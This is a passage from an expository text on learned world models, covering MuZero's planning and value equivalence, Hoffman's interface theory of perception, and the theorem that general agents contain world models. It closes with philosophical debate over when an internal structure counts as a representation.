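A network can also learn a physical regularity but fail to maintain it in its own predictions. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, trained three networks on videos of a swinging pendulum and found that each had learned a quantity closely related to the pendulum's energy. This quantity stayed almost constant while the network processed a video, but drifted when the network predicted 50 frames by itself. Holding the quantity near its starting value reduced the prediction errors by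 only about 3%, and in one of the three networks some arbitrary corrections helped more.

### Kepler's model and Newton's

Liu and colleagues argue that a good world model must do more than predict, because a network can predict well by fitting curves to its training data. They consider Newton's approach real understanding because it describes the mechanism that produces the orbits.

But a network that fits ellipses does have a model. If the sun's pull is fixed, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel, and vice versa. The two descriptions are therefore isomorphic, and either is enough to predict the planet's path as long as nothing disturbs it. Kepler's description, which uses the ellipse, has the advantage that the ellipse stays the same as the planet moves.

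The two models make different predictions when something disturbs the planet's orbit. Suppose a collision raises the speed of the planet in the example from 1 to 1.2 without changing its direction. In Newton's model, only the velocity changes, and the same calculation as before gives a distance of 2.57 at the far end of the new orbit. The old ellipse also contains enough information to work out the new one, but the rule for doing so comes from Newton's mechanics, and a network trained only on undisturbed orbits can predict them without learning that rule. If the network fitted a single ellipse to the last 100 positions, it would mix positions from before and after the collision, and its predictions would be wrong until all 100 came from after the collision.

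The ellipse-fitting network has a good model of how planets move when left alone but not of how they respond to a push, so it covers the transition function only for the case where nobody acts. The detours in the taxi study were also interventions, and they harmed performance most in networks trained only on efficient routes. For undisturbed orbits, though, networks that could use a long history of positions predicted more accurately in Liu and colleagues' tests than those that computed Newtonian forces, because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to an error in any one of them.

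## MuZero and simulated foragers: keeping only what affects the payoff

Researchers trained the taxi and orbit networks to predict whatever came next in their data. MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, learns an internal model that predicts only the reward for an action, how well the game is likely to go afterwards, and which action to take next. The model isn't trained to predict what the board or screen will look like.

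*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019; published in *Nature* in 2020) introduced MuZero. The program had to learn from experience where each move in Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) would lead, whereas AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, used the rules of the games to work this out. MuZero also learned 57 Atari video games from the images on the screen.

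### One planning step

MuZero's model has three parts, which its designers call h, g and f:

- h turns the recent observations into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
- g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and calculates a reward and the next hidden state.
- f takes a hidden state and calculates its value (the total reward to expect from there on) and a probability for each action.

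MuZero's h and g do similar jobs to h and next′ in the clock example, except that g also depends on the action. To choose a move in Go, the program goes through these steps:

1. It uses h to turn the present board into a hidden state.
2. It picks a possible move and uses g to calculate the hidden state that would follow.
3. It goes on picking moves in this way until it reaches a hidden state that is new to the search.
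4. It uses f to calculate the value of the new hidden state and the probabilities of the moves from there.
5. It averages the new value into its estimate for every move on the path.

MuZero repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has run 800 simulations, all inside its own model. The more often the search has tried a move from the current position, the more likely MuZero is to play it.

In step 2, the search picks the move with the highest score. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give the formula, which is roughly

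score = estimated value + 1.25 × probability from f × √(tries of all moves) / (1 + tries of this move).

Suppose two moves both have an estimated value of 0.5. The search has tried the first eight times and the second once, and f gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The first scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.8 × 3/9 = 0.83, and the second scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 3/2 = 0.88. The search tries the second move next, although f gives it a lower probability.

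To train the model, MuZero takes a position from an earlier game and runs g through the next five actions it took in that game. It compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, the predicted values with how the game went, and the move probabilities from f with the results of the search. It then adjusts h, g and f together to reduce the errors.

This training doesn't impose the homomorphism condition. If MuZero encodes a board with h and then applies g for a move, the result has to lead to the same predictions as the code that h gives to the real next board, but the two codes need not be equal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a later version, EfficientZero, that also penalises the difference between the two codes, which pushes the model towards the condition.

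MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat the best previous program, which did not plan with a model, in 42 of them. In Go, its search performed as well as AlphaZero's even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. Longer searches helped much less in Atari.

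### When two models are equivalent

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a theory of models like MuZero's. A planning agent uses its model to update its estimates of how good each state is. If v(*s*′) is the present estimate for state *s*′, the updated value of state *s* under a policy π is

the sum of π(*a* | *s*) · [r(*s*, *a*) + γ · (the sum of P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · v(*s*′) over all states *s*′)] over all actions *a*.

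Here r is the immediate reward, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions v if they give the same updates in every state for every policy and value function in those sets.

Suppose a tourist is standing at a crossroads. The street on the left leads to a café, the one straight ahead to a library, and the one on the right to a park, which makes four states in all. A simplified model merges the café and the library, so it gives each of them a probability of one half whether the tourist goes left or straight on. Let a place that meets the tourist's need be worth 10 and any other place 0, with γ = 0.9 and no reward on the way:

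| Street | Shelter from rain: real update | Shelter: simplified model | A drink: real update | A drink: simplified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (café) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Straight on (library) | 9 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Right (park) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Merging the café and the library does no harm if the tourist wants to get out of the rain, but a thirsty tourist using the simplified model would have no reason to prefer the café.

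Whether two models are equivalent depends on the policies considered as well as the tasks. If the only policy is to toss a coin between going left and going straight on, both models give an update of 4.5 for a drink. They are equivalent for that policy, but a tourist who planned using only that policy would never discover that going left is better.

Adding tasks can rule out models but cannot readmit any. Let *c*, *l* and *p* be a model's probabilities that going left leads to the café, the library and the park. The shelter task requires 10*c* + 10*l* = 10, so *p* must be zero, but *c* and *l* can take any values that add up to 1. The drink task requires 10*c* = 10, which leaves only the true model of that street. A third task that only the library can satisfy would rule out nothing more, because its values are those for shelter minus those for a drink. More generally, Grimm and colleagues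 prove that a model that gives the right updates for every policy and every value function must be the true one.

They also show why trying to predict everything can be a mistake. If a model is too small to be exact, the version that best predicts the next state may give the wrong updates, even when another model of the same size would give the right ones. The version that predicts best uses some of its limited capacity on details that don't affect the values. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), likewise criticises the usual methods because they model parts of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

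### Unfamiliar actions

He et al. tested how close MuZero's training comes to producing a value-equivalent model. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards those actions actually earned.

Predictions over short sequences were very accurate, but errors grew with sequence length, even when the agent behaved as usual. Errors were also larger for actions the agent was unlikely to take. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, a model from early in training was badly wrong about the policies the same agent learned later. This limits what planning can achieve, because a search can't find a better policy if the model predicts that policy's rewards incorrectly.

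MuZero's search normally favours the actions to which f gives high probabilities. When He and colleagues removed this guidance and relied on the model alone, the search failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. In the pole task it worked to some extent, but far less well than a search with the true rules. They conclude that the guidance also keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate.

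This is compatible with MuZero's success in Go, where its search has the same guidance. But it means MuZero's strength is poor evidence that its model is right about moves it seldom makes. The taxi networks that had learned only efficient routes showed a similar weakness when researchers forced them to detour. Like the successor representation, MuZero's model depends partly on the policy the agent followed while learning.

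### Learned world models in 2026

Most current world models keep more of the environment than MuZero's does. In October 2026, Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, still found the term "world model" ambiguous, because researchers apply it to systems that predict very different things:

| What the model learns to predict | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
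| Future images | Genie, video generators | Much of an image is irrelevant to the task |
| Its own next hidden state, from which it can also reconstruct the image | Dreamer | Reconstruction still uses capacity on irrelevant detail |
| Its own next hidden state, without reconstruction | V-JEPA, LeWorldModel | The hidden state may contain nothing useful |
| Reward, value and policy | MuZero and its successors | The hidden state may lack what a new task needs |

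The difficulty with V-JEPA and LeWorldModel is that a network can predict its next hidden state perfectly by turning every image into the same numbers. LeWorldModel avoids this by pushing its hidden states to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. MuZero already has some protection because a constant hidden state could not predict different rewards.

Video is plentiful, but it seldom comes with labels for the actions taken in it. A model that learns from it may be able to predict what people usually do next but not what a particular action would cause. Genie addresses this by inferring a set of actions from unlabelled video, so that a user can control the video it generates. Someone still has to match those actions to commands that a robot can carry out.

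MuZero uses its model to search before each action, while Dreamer uses its model to generate experience for training its policy. According to Zhu, recent work has applied the second method to robots to reduce the number of expensive real-world trials. Other new systems, called world-action models, learn to predict actions and their consequences together.

MuZero's approach remains in use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) gives it a chapter and covers several successors, including Stochastic MuZero, which can play games of chance such as backgammon. But a robot that has to cook, clean and fetch has several goals, like the tourist who may want either shelter or a drink. Training its model on rewards for cooking does little to make it record where the broom is. According to He and colleagues, predicting observations may also help a model generalise when data are scarce,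 because each image gives it more to learn from than a single reward does.

### Perception as an interface

The psychologist Donald Hoffman makes a similar argument about animals but draws a far more radical conclusion. Accurate perception can spread by natural selection only if it helps an animal survive and reproduce. His paper *The Interface Theory of Perception* argues that accurate perceptions generally lose to equally complex ones tuned to fitness. He compares perception to a computer desktop, where the icons help people use the machine but look nothing like the circuits inside it. One of his examples is an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with shiny brown beer bottles.

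*Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) defines three kinds of perception in terms close to those of the clock example. A "naive realist" has perceptions that are isomorphic to the world, while those of a "critical realist" need only be a homomorphic image of it. An "interface" can match states of the world with perceptions in any way.

In the contests they simulated, two agents take turns to choose among three territories. In the simplest version, each territory has between 1 and 100 units of food. One type of agent sees the exact amounts, and the other sees only green if the amount is above a certain boundary and red if it is not. Seeing more takes longer, so the two-colour agent chooses first when the two types meet. With the boundary at 58, which is close to the best choice, the average amounts of food are:

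| Agent and opponent | Two-colour agent chooses first | A coin decides who chooses first |
|---|---|---|
| Exact against exact | 63 | 63 |
| Two-colour against exact | 70 | 57 |
| Exact against two-colour | 55 | 65 |
| Two-colour against two-colour | 59 | 59 |

If the two-colour agent chooses first, it does better than an exact agent would against either kind of opponent (70 to 63 and 59 to 55), so it eventually takes over the population. If a coin toss decides who chooses first, the exact agent does better against both. Mark and colleagues also subtract the energy the exact agent spends on seeing more, which lowers its score. This version of the contest therefore shows that seeing more detail can take more energy than it brings in, but not that accuracy itself is a disadvantage. The two-colour agent preserves the order of the amounts, so it counts as a critical realist.

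Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, distinguish how much information an agent has from how relevant it is to the task. Their world has four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and one task is to name the first digit. An agent that only distinguishes the first two states from the last two has one bit of information and is always right. An agent that confuses 00 with 10 but recognises the other two states has 1.5 bits on average and is right only 75% of the time. But if an agent keeps the distinctions it already makes and can add new ones without penalty, the best score it can reach never falls.

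Hoffman's stronger claim concerns payoffs that don't simply rise with the amount of a resource. An animal can die from too little water or too much, so it may do better if it sees both as one colour and the right amount as another. It can then tell how good the amount is, but not whether a bad amount is too high or too low.

### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, turned the claim into a theorem that doesn't depend on the resources needed to obtain information. The theorem compares two ways of using the same senses. The "Truth" strategy finds the most probable state of the world behind each perception and uses that state's payoff. The "Fitness-only" strategy averages the payoffs of all the states that could have produced the perception, weighted by their probabilities.

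Suppose a thirsty animal must choose between a blue pool and a green pool. A blue pool has a 40% chance of holding the ideal amount of water, worth 10, a 30% chance of holding too little and a 30% chance of holding too much, both worth 0. A green pool has a 90% chance of holding slightly less than the ideal amount, worth 8, and a 10% chance of holding a useless amount, worth 0. The Truth strategy compares 10 with 8 and chooses the blue pool. The Fitness-only strategy compares the expected payoffs, 0.4 × 10 = 4 and 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and chooses the green pool.

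If payoffs and prior probabilities are random, the theorem says that Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction with a probability of at least

(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1),

where |X| is the number of different perceptions the animal can have. *Further N-Frame networking dynamics of conscious observer-self agents*, which builds on the theorem, also gives this bound. It is one third for four perceptions and about 98% for a hundred.

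The Truth strategy fails in this example because it ignores its own uncertainty, not because it models the world. An agent that kept an accurate belief state, as an ideal observer of the three-state process does, would also calculate average payoffs of 4 and 7.2 and choose the green pool. Even the Fitness-only strategy uses the probabilities of the real states. Natural selection might instead build each colour's average payoff into an animal without any record of the probabilities, but that animal couldn't recalculate the averages if its needs changed.

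The theorem assumes that the animal knows its payoff function and that it stays fixed during the contest. It also counts every mathematically possible payoff function, most of which jump up and down without any pattern. *Interfacing consciousness* draws on a related argument by Prakash, Fields and colleagues in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (2020). They argue that payoff functions in general don't preserve the structure of the world, so the symmetries an animal perceives need not exist in the world. But real payoffs are not a random sample of all possible functions. If 50 units of water are good for an animal, for example, 51 are usually almost as good.

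### Changing needs

Other critics accept that selection acts only on payoffs but deny that this favours inaccurate perception. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), for example, argues that in vision, fitness requires accurate internal models.

In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, the philosopher Manolo Martínez examines what happens when an agent can't decide what to do from one sense alone. In a version of Hoffman's model, an agent chooses among three items by their perceived colours, each determined by a cue between 0 and 1. The payoff is highest when the cue is near 0.5. When there are four colours and the agent always picks the item whose colour is highest in a fixed ranking, the best order-preserving perception earns 0.48 and the best interface 0.67.

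Most of this gap comes from the rule. An agent earns about 0.63 if it sees low, middle and high cues as three colours and always prefers the middle one, even though its perceptions preserve the cues' order.

Martínez then adds a second source of information, based on bark beetles, which choose trees by both smell and bark colour. The best smell strength is 0.2 on dark trees and 0.8 on light ones. The best interface earns 0.44, because its smell system has no information about the kind of tree. A system that preserves the order of smell strengths earns 0.66, because the beetle can prefer weak smells on dark trees and strong smells on light ones. The interface agents in this comparison used the same ranking for both kinds of tree, so part of the advantage again comes from a more flexible rule.

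*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which perception evolves under changing goals. Each agent sees each of 11 amounts of a resource as either red or green. In each of 100 rounds, the agent learns which payoff function applies and chooses the colour with the higher expected payoff. Agents that earn more leave more offspring, which inherit their parent's way of colouring the amounts, with occasional mutations. The researchers call a perception veridical if all the amounts seen as one colour are lower than all the amounts seen as the other.

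With a single payoff function, a non-veridical perception won in 92% of the simulations, as Hoffman would expect. With 200 functions, veridical perception won in most of them, and with 2,000 it won in 97%. With just two very different functions, veridical perception won every time. About 99% of all possible perceptions in this model are non-veridical, so veridical perceptions can't have won by being more common.

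The agents could act differently for each goal but could not change how they saw the resource. Berke and colleagues admit that psychologists dispute whether human perception is this inflexible. If perception could change with each goal, a separate interface for each goal might do just as well. The same would be true of an animal with more dimensions of perception than tasks, since it could devote one dimension to each task.

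Berke and colleagues conclude that people see the world as it is, but their simulations support a much weaker claim. The typical winning forager saw roughly the lower half of the amounts as one colour and the upper half as the other, so it could tell a low amount from a high one, whatever its current goal, but not a 7 from an 11. Berke and colleagues accept that Hoffman's theory may be right about animals with few goals, such as a dung beetle that has only one use for its ball of dung.

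## An agent that must meet many goals: a proof that it encodes its environment

Some sets of goals require a much more detailed model than the simulated foragers needed. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if an agent does well enough at a sufficiently varied set of goals, its policy determines the environment's transition function to within a known error. The proof does not depend on the agent's design or training. It is partly a reply to Brooks, who hoped that robots could become intelligent without a model of the world.

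### The environment, the goals and the failure rate

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state, the transition function never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The last condition rules out irreversible mistakes, so the theorem doesn't cover a robot that could smash a vase beyond repair.

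The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, now, in the next step or eventually. Larger goals put these sub-goals in order, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher in the next step". They can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine, which takes several steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. The goal depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence, so the kitchen goal has a depth of 2.

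The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal up to depth *n*,

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance.

If the best policy would deal with the broken machine 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must do so at least 48% of the time.

### An either-or choice

Suppose a robot sometimes has to push open a door that sticks. Each push opens it with probability 0.7, and the door then swings shut again. Someone who doesn't know this probability can find out about it by giving the robot a goal with two alternatives:

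- Beep, then push the door five times and have it open at most *k* times.
- Flash a light, then push the door five times and have it open more than *k* times.

The robot has to beep or flash before it touches the door, so its first action reveals which alternative it has chosen. The chances of success are:

| *k* | At most *k* openings | More than *k* openings | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
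| 0 | 0.002 | 0.998 | flash |
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.969 | flash |
| 2 | 0.163 | 0.837 | flash |
| 3 | 0.472 | 0.528 | flash |
| 4 | 0.832 | 0.168 | beep |

A perfect robot switches from flashing to beeping at *k* = 4, the median number of openings. The median is always close to the number of pushes multiplied by the probability of an opening, so Richens and colleagues estimate that probability by subtracting a half from *k* and dividing by the number of pushes, which gives (4 − 0.5)/5 = 0.7. This is exactly right partly by luck, because the robot would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.69 and 0.87. Using more pushes narrows that range.

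An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong point, but that point must be close to the right one. With δ = 0.2, it may beep at *k* = 3, because 0.472 is more than 0.8 × 0.528. It can't beep at *k* = 2, because its chance of success would be far too low.

Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function. The robot needs to be competent only at these either-or goals, a small fraction of the goals up to the same depth.

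### How accurate the recovered model is

Let P be the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate. The theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each push uses two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result. The beep or flash adds one more, so a goal with 25 pushes has depth 51. If P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but the same error bound holds if its δ is still 0.9 at depth 501.

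For an event with P = 0.01, the error limit at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability. The either-or choices give little information about such an event because it will probably not happen in 25 attempts (0.99²⁵ = 0.78). A perfect agent would make the same choices for any probability from zero to about 2.7%. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with a limited goal depth or an imperfect success rate may not have to learn some rare transitions.

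However, the formula limits the error of only one extraction method, and other goals can reveal more. Suppose the agent must choose between seeing the 1% event in a single attempt and having the sticking door open several times in a row. The chance of twelve openings in a row is 1.4%, and the chance of thirteen is 0.97%, so a perfect agent will prefer twelve openings to the rare event, and the rare event to thirteen openings. An agent that was perfect at every goal of depth 51 therefore couldn't ignore a 1% event. Rare transitions can still go unlearned if they are much rarer than 1%, if the agent often fails, or if its goals never require such comparisons.

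### One step, or one reward

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next step can act perfectly on all of them without encoding any transition probabilities. It needs to know only which action is best for each target. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then perfect, so the same policy is compatible with a given transition having any probability from 0 to 1.

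Such a policy can still carry some information. If a perfect robot pushes a door rather than pulling it, pushing must be at least as likely to open it as pulling. This rules out some pairs of probabilities but doesn't limit either one separately.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how much information a policy carries if it is the best one for a single reward function. They start by treating all possible transition functions as equally likely. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ policies that assign one action to each state. Each is the best policy in an equal share of the possible environments, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment that suits one policy into an environment that suits another. Learning which policy is best therefore provides

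20 × log₂ 5 ≈ 46 bits.

The transition function contains 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent probabilities. The 46-bit figure holds for any reward that differs between at least two states, and for several ways of adding up rewards over time. An agent with one goal can therefore act perfectly and still reveal very little about its environment. This fits the theory of value equivalence behind models like MuZero's.

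### Twenty states and five actions

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most 5 possible results. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. They then gave the agents goals similar to the choice between a rare event and a run of openings, and estimated the transition function from the agents' first actions.

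| Steps of experience | Average error, goals up to depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst failure rate was δ = 1, for which the theorem guarantees nothing. The method still worked because the agents' average failure rate was low.

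Deeper goals reduced the error at first but made little difference beyond depth 100. Beyond that depth, most of the error probably came from the agents' limited experience. In a walk of 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times on average. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries typically gives an error of about 0.03, close to the error in the table.

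The researchers had programmed these agents to estimate the transition function from experience and to plan with it. The extraction method had no access to those estimates, so its success shows that it can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one. The experiment doesn't test whether an agent built without a model acquires one.

### Random choices and simpler goals

The theorem assumes that an agent always takes the same action in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose at random, if their failure rate is below one half. An agent that chose between beeping and flashing by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and nobody could learn anything about the door from its choices.

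Random choices weaken the guarantee. With 25 attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the maximum error is 0.18 instead of 0.1. With δ = 0.4, the maximum error rises to 0.28.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. In the original proof, "at most *k* openings" covers every order in which those openings could occur. With 25 pushes, the two alternatives together cover 2²⁵ sequences, or about 34 million. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, such as "the door opens three times in a row, or it stays shut once".

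With the sticking door, a perfect robot would choose three openings in a row (0.7³ = 0.343) over one failure (0.3), but one failure over four openings in a row (0.7⁴ = 0.240). These two choices place the probability that the door opens between 0.68 and 0.72. For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *n*)/*n* as the goal depth *n* grows, faster than the 1/√*n* in the original bound. The experiment with 20 states had already used goals of this kind, but without such a strong guarantee.

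### Hidden states

Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that can't see the true state of the environment, even if all states look the same to them. Such an agent could not learn the transition probabilities from what it sees, but if it does well at the goals, its policy must still contain those probabilities.

This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. After beeping or flashing, the robot can wander at random until it has pushed the door the required number of times, and it never needs to know that it has met the goal. It needs knowledge only to choose its first action, and a designer or a training process with access to the true states would have to supply that knowledge.

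Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to the agent's observations instead. If everything looks the same to the agent, it can meet such goals perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false, because wandering at random would no longer be the best policy.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, deals with hidden states in a way closer to an animal's situation. The agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Suppose two different histories end with the same observation, but an event has a 90% chance after one and a 10% chance after the other. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases must bet the same way, so it wins only half the time on average, while an agent that distinguished them could win 90% of the time. An agent that wins much more than half the time must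 therefore have a memory that distinguishes the two histories, as the belief states in the three-state process did.

Bets at even odds show only whether the agent treats an event as more likely than not. Nayebi proves that even perfect such bets can't in general distinguish a probability of, say, 60% from one of 80%. To find the agent's probability, someone has to offer it a choice between a bet on the event and each of a series of lotteries with known chances, and see where its preference changes.

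### Changed environments

The 2025 theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. An earlier paper by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) varied the environment. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), their result shows that an agent that does well across a family of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model, which is a model of what affects what.

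An agent needs to know more about its environment if it must still meet its goals after the environment changes. Suppose a button turns on a lamp and a fan in the same step with probability 0.8, and otherwise neither comes on. The lamp may have a sensor that starts the fan, or the fan's motor may power the lamp. The transition function is the same in both cases, so a robot can pursue any goal in this environment without knowing which is true. But if someone takes out the bulb, the fan will still work only if it doesn't depend on the lamp. A robot that has to keep the room cool after such a change needs to know the direction of the dependence. Hayek's linkage between the crowing cock and the sunrise also lacked information about the direction of dependence.

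Richens and colleagues use a similar example, with two variables instead of the lamp and the fan, to show that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to changed environments than to pursue new goals in the same environment.

The transition function contains some causal information, since it gives the effects of the agent's own actions. But as Nayebi notes, it doesn't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. If each of two buttons turns on a light half the time, the transition function doesn't show whether the second button would have worked on an occasion when the first one failed.

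### Information that the agent may never use

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model. The agent might not use the model to plan, or for anything else. The conference version of their paper is Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), *General agents need world models*, but "contain" describes the result better than "need".

An agent that uses a lookup table illustrates the difference. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 attempts, the original proof uses 25 either-or choices for each combination, or 50,000 in all. Someone who knew the transition function could list the right first action for each choice in a table. An agent that looked up its first action there and then acted at random would do as well at these goals as any agent could.

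The table contains the transition probabilities. Each one corresponds to the place where a row of 25 entries changes from "flash" to "beep". But the agent never combines two probabilities to work out where a series of actions would lead. In Craik's terms, it has the symbols but performs no operations on them that would imitate the outside process.

Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical agent could store a table with a separate answer for each. An agent would have to work out its answers from something more compact, and a model of the environment is an obvious candidate. This is Hayek's argument from economy again, and it goes beyond the theorem, which doesn't limit the agent's size.

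### The agent or the extraction procedure?

A powerful probe can compute a board position that the network did not compute. Richens and colleagues argue that their method avoids this problem. It uses only the agent's choices, is not trained on the true transition probabilities, and works the same way for any agent and environment that meet the conditions. The procedure contains no information about any particular door, so if it recovers the right probability, that information must have come from the agent.

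This argument is convincing as long as the agent is competent, but the procedure also produces numbers for an agent that isn't. If a robot always beeped, the procedure would produce a very low estimate of how often the door opens. Trusting the result therefore requires separate evidence that the agent succeeds at the goals, which has to come from tests in the real environment. The procedure also can't show whether the agent itself divides the world into the listed states, because the person who asks the questions supplies that list.

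Richens and colleagues offer another interpretation that doesn't require the agent to achieve its goals. If an agent acts consistently with some model of its own, right or wrong, the procedure recovers that model. But this assumes that the agent has a model, which is what the original theorem was meant to prove.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the inference can go badly wrong without evidence that the agent is competent. If an agent does poorly at a set of goals, one can construct a false transition function under which the same behaviour would count as good. The behaviour alone therefore can't establish which transition function is right.

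### Is any agent that general?

Lu and colleagues mainly criticise the requirement that an agent keep to the same failure rate on every goal. They prove that an imperfect agent that chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone can't keep to any failure rate below 1 as the goals get deeper. For example, if an agent does 99% as well as possible at one stage of a task and has to repeat that stage 500 times, its chance of success falls to less than 1% of the best possible chance. The theorem's guarantee of unlimited accuracy at a fixed failure rate therefore applies to few real agents, if any.

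They propose checking one transition at a time instead. If an agent does well at goals that depend on a particular transition, its choices give an accurate estimate of that transition's probability, even if it does badly at other goals. In one of their tests, with goals of depth 100, the error was guaranteed to be at most 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the original theorem.

Another test used a maze with 625 states. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at transitions that had passed the check, but it often went round in circles when it had to reach a pen and some paper at transitions that had failed. The check needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, so we can use it to find where an agent's model is reliable but not to learn about an environment that nobody has measured.

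Nayebi limits the average failure rate, as in the experiment with 20 states, rather than requiring success at every goal. This is more realistic, but it weakens the guarantee because the part of Nayebi's error bound that comes from failure doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper.

Harwood and colleagues object that the goals feel unnatural. Few people would ask a robot to push a door 25 times and have it open at most 17 times. Cifuentes's simpler goals are less open to this objection, although a run of successes followed by nothing useful is still an odd thing to want. Ordinary goals might force an agent to learn the same probabilities, but only if the best way to achieve those goals depends on them. A robot that cleans an office every night needs to know how likely the door is to stick if it has to choose between that door and a longer way round. If the door is the only way in, the robot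 should keep pushing however likely the door is to stick.

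## When an internal structure counts as a representation

An agent that met its goals by looking up every answer in a table would contain its environment's transition probabilities without working anything out from them. Philosophers disagree about whether such a table represents the environment. It can't represent the environment merely by sharing an order with it, because shared orders are too common.

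### Three cities and three pebbles

Lisbon, Madrid and Rome lie in that order from west to east. We can match any three pebbles with them, A with Lisbon, B with Madrid and C with Rome. In logic, a relation among the pebbles is just a set of ordered pairs, so we can define one that holds from A to B, from B to C and from A to C, and nowhere else. This relation holds between two pebbles exactly when "west of" holds between their cities, so the pebbles and the cities are isomorphic under these two relations.

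Three pebbles make nine ordered pairs, counting each pebble paired with itself, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible relations among them. Six of these relations put the pebbles in a single line from first to last. Each of the six matches the order of the three cities, but it matches the order of any other three things in a line equally well.

In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's claim that we can know the structure of the external world but not its qualities. Newman argued that any collection of things can have any structure, provided it has the right number of members. Someone who knows only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure therefore knows no more than how many things the world contains.

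Newman considered the defence that only "real" relations count, and that a bare list of pairs is "fictitious". This defence excludes very little, because once the pebbles have names, the relation "has a name earlier in the alphabet than" puts them in the same order and is more than a list of pairs. Russell would have needed a way to tell important relations from trivial ones, and Newman saw no way to do that for events that nobody perceives.

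We can tell which relations among the internal states of a brain or machine are used by finding out which ones affect what happens next. Suppose a driverless van holds three coloured pebbles in an upright tube, and each colour stands for a city. A sensor reads the colour of the lowest pebble, the van drives to the matching city, and the pebble drops out. If the pebbles are in west-to-east order, the van reaches Rome without doubling back. Swapping two pebbles changes the route. The pebbles' order by weight may match the cities just as well, but the van would take the same route if all three weighed the same. Most philosophers who base representation on structure now hold some version of the view that the system must use the relations that match its environment, though they disagree about what counts as use.

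### Resemblance and the job of a map

Robert Cummins held that sameness of structure is enough for representation. *Structural and indicator representations* (Nirshberg and Shapiro, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with this view using a rough map of Madison, Wisconsin, which might fit another city, an amusement park or an office floor equally well. On Cummins's view, the map represents all of them, and its function on a particular occasion determines which one matters.

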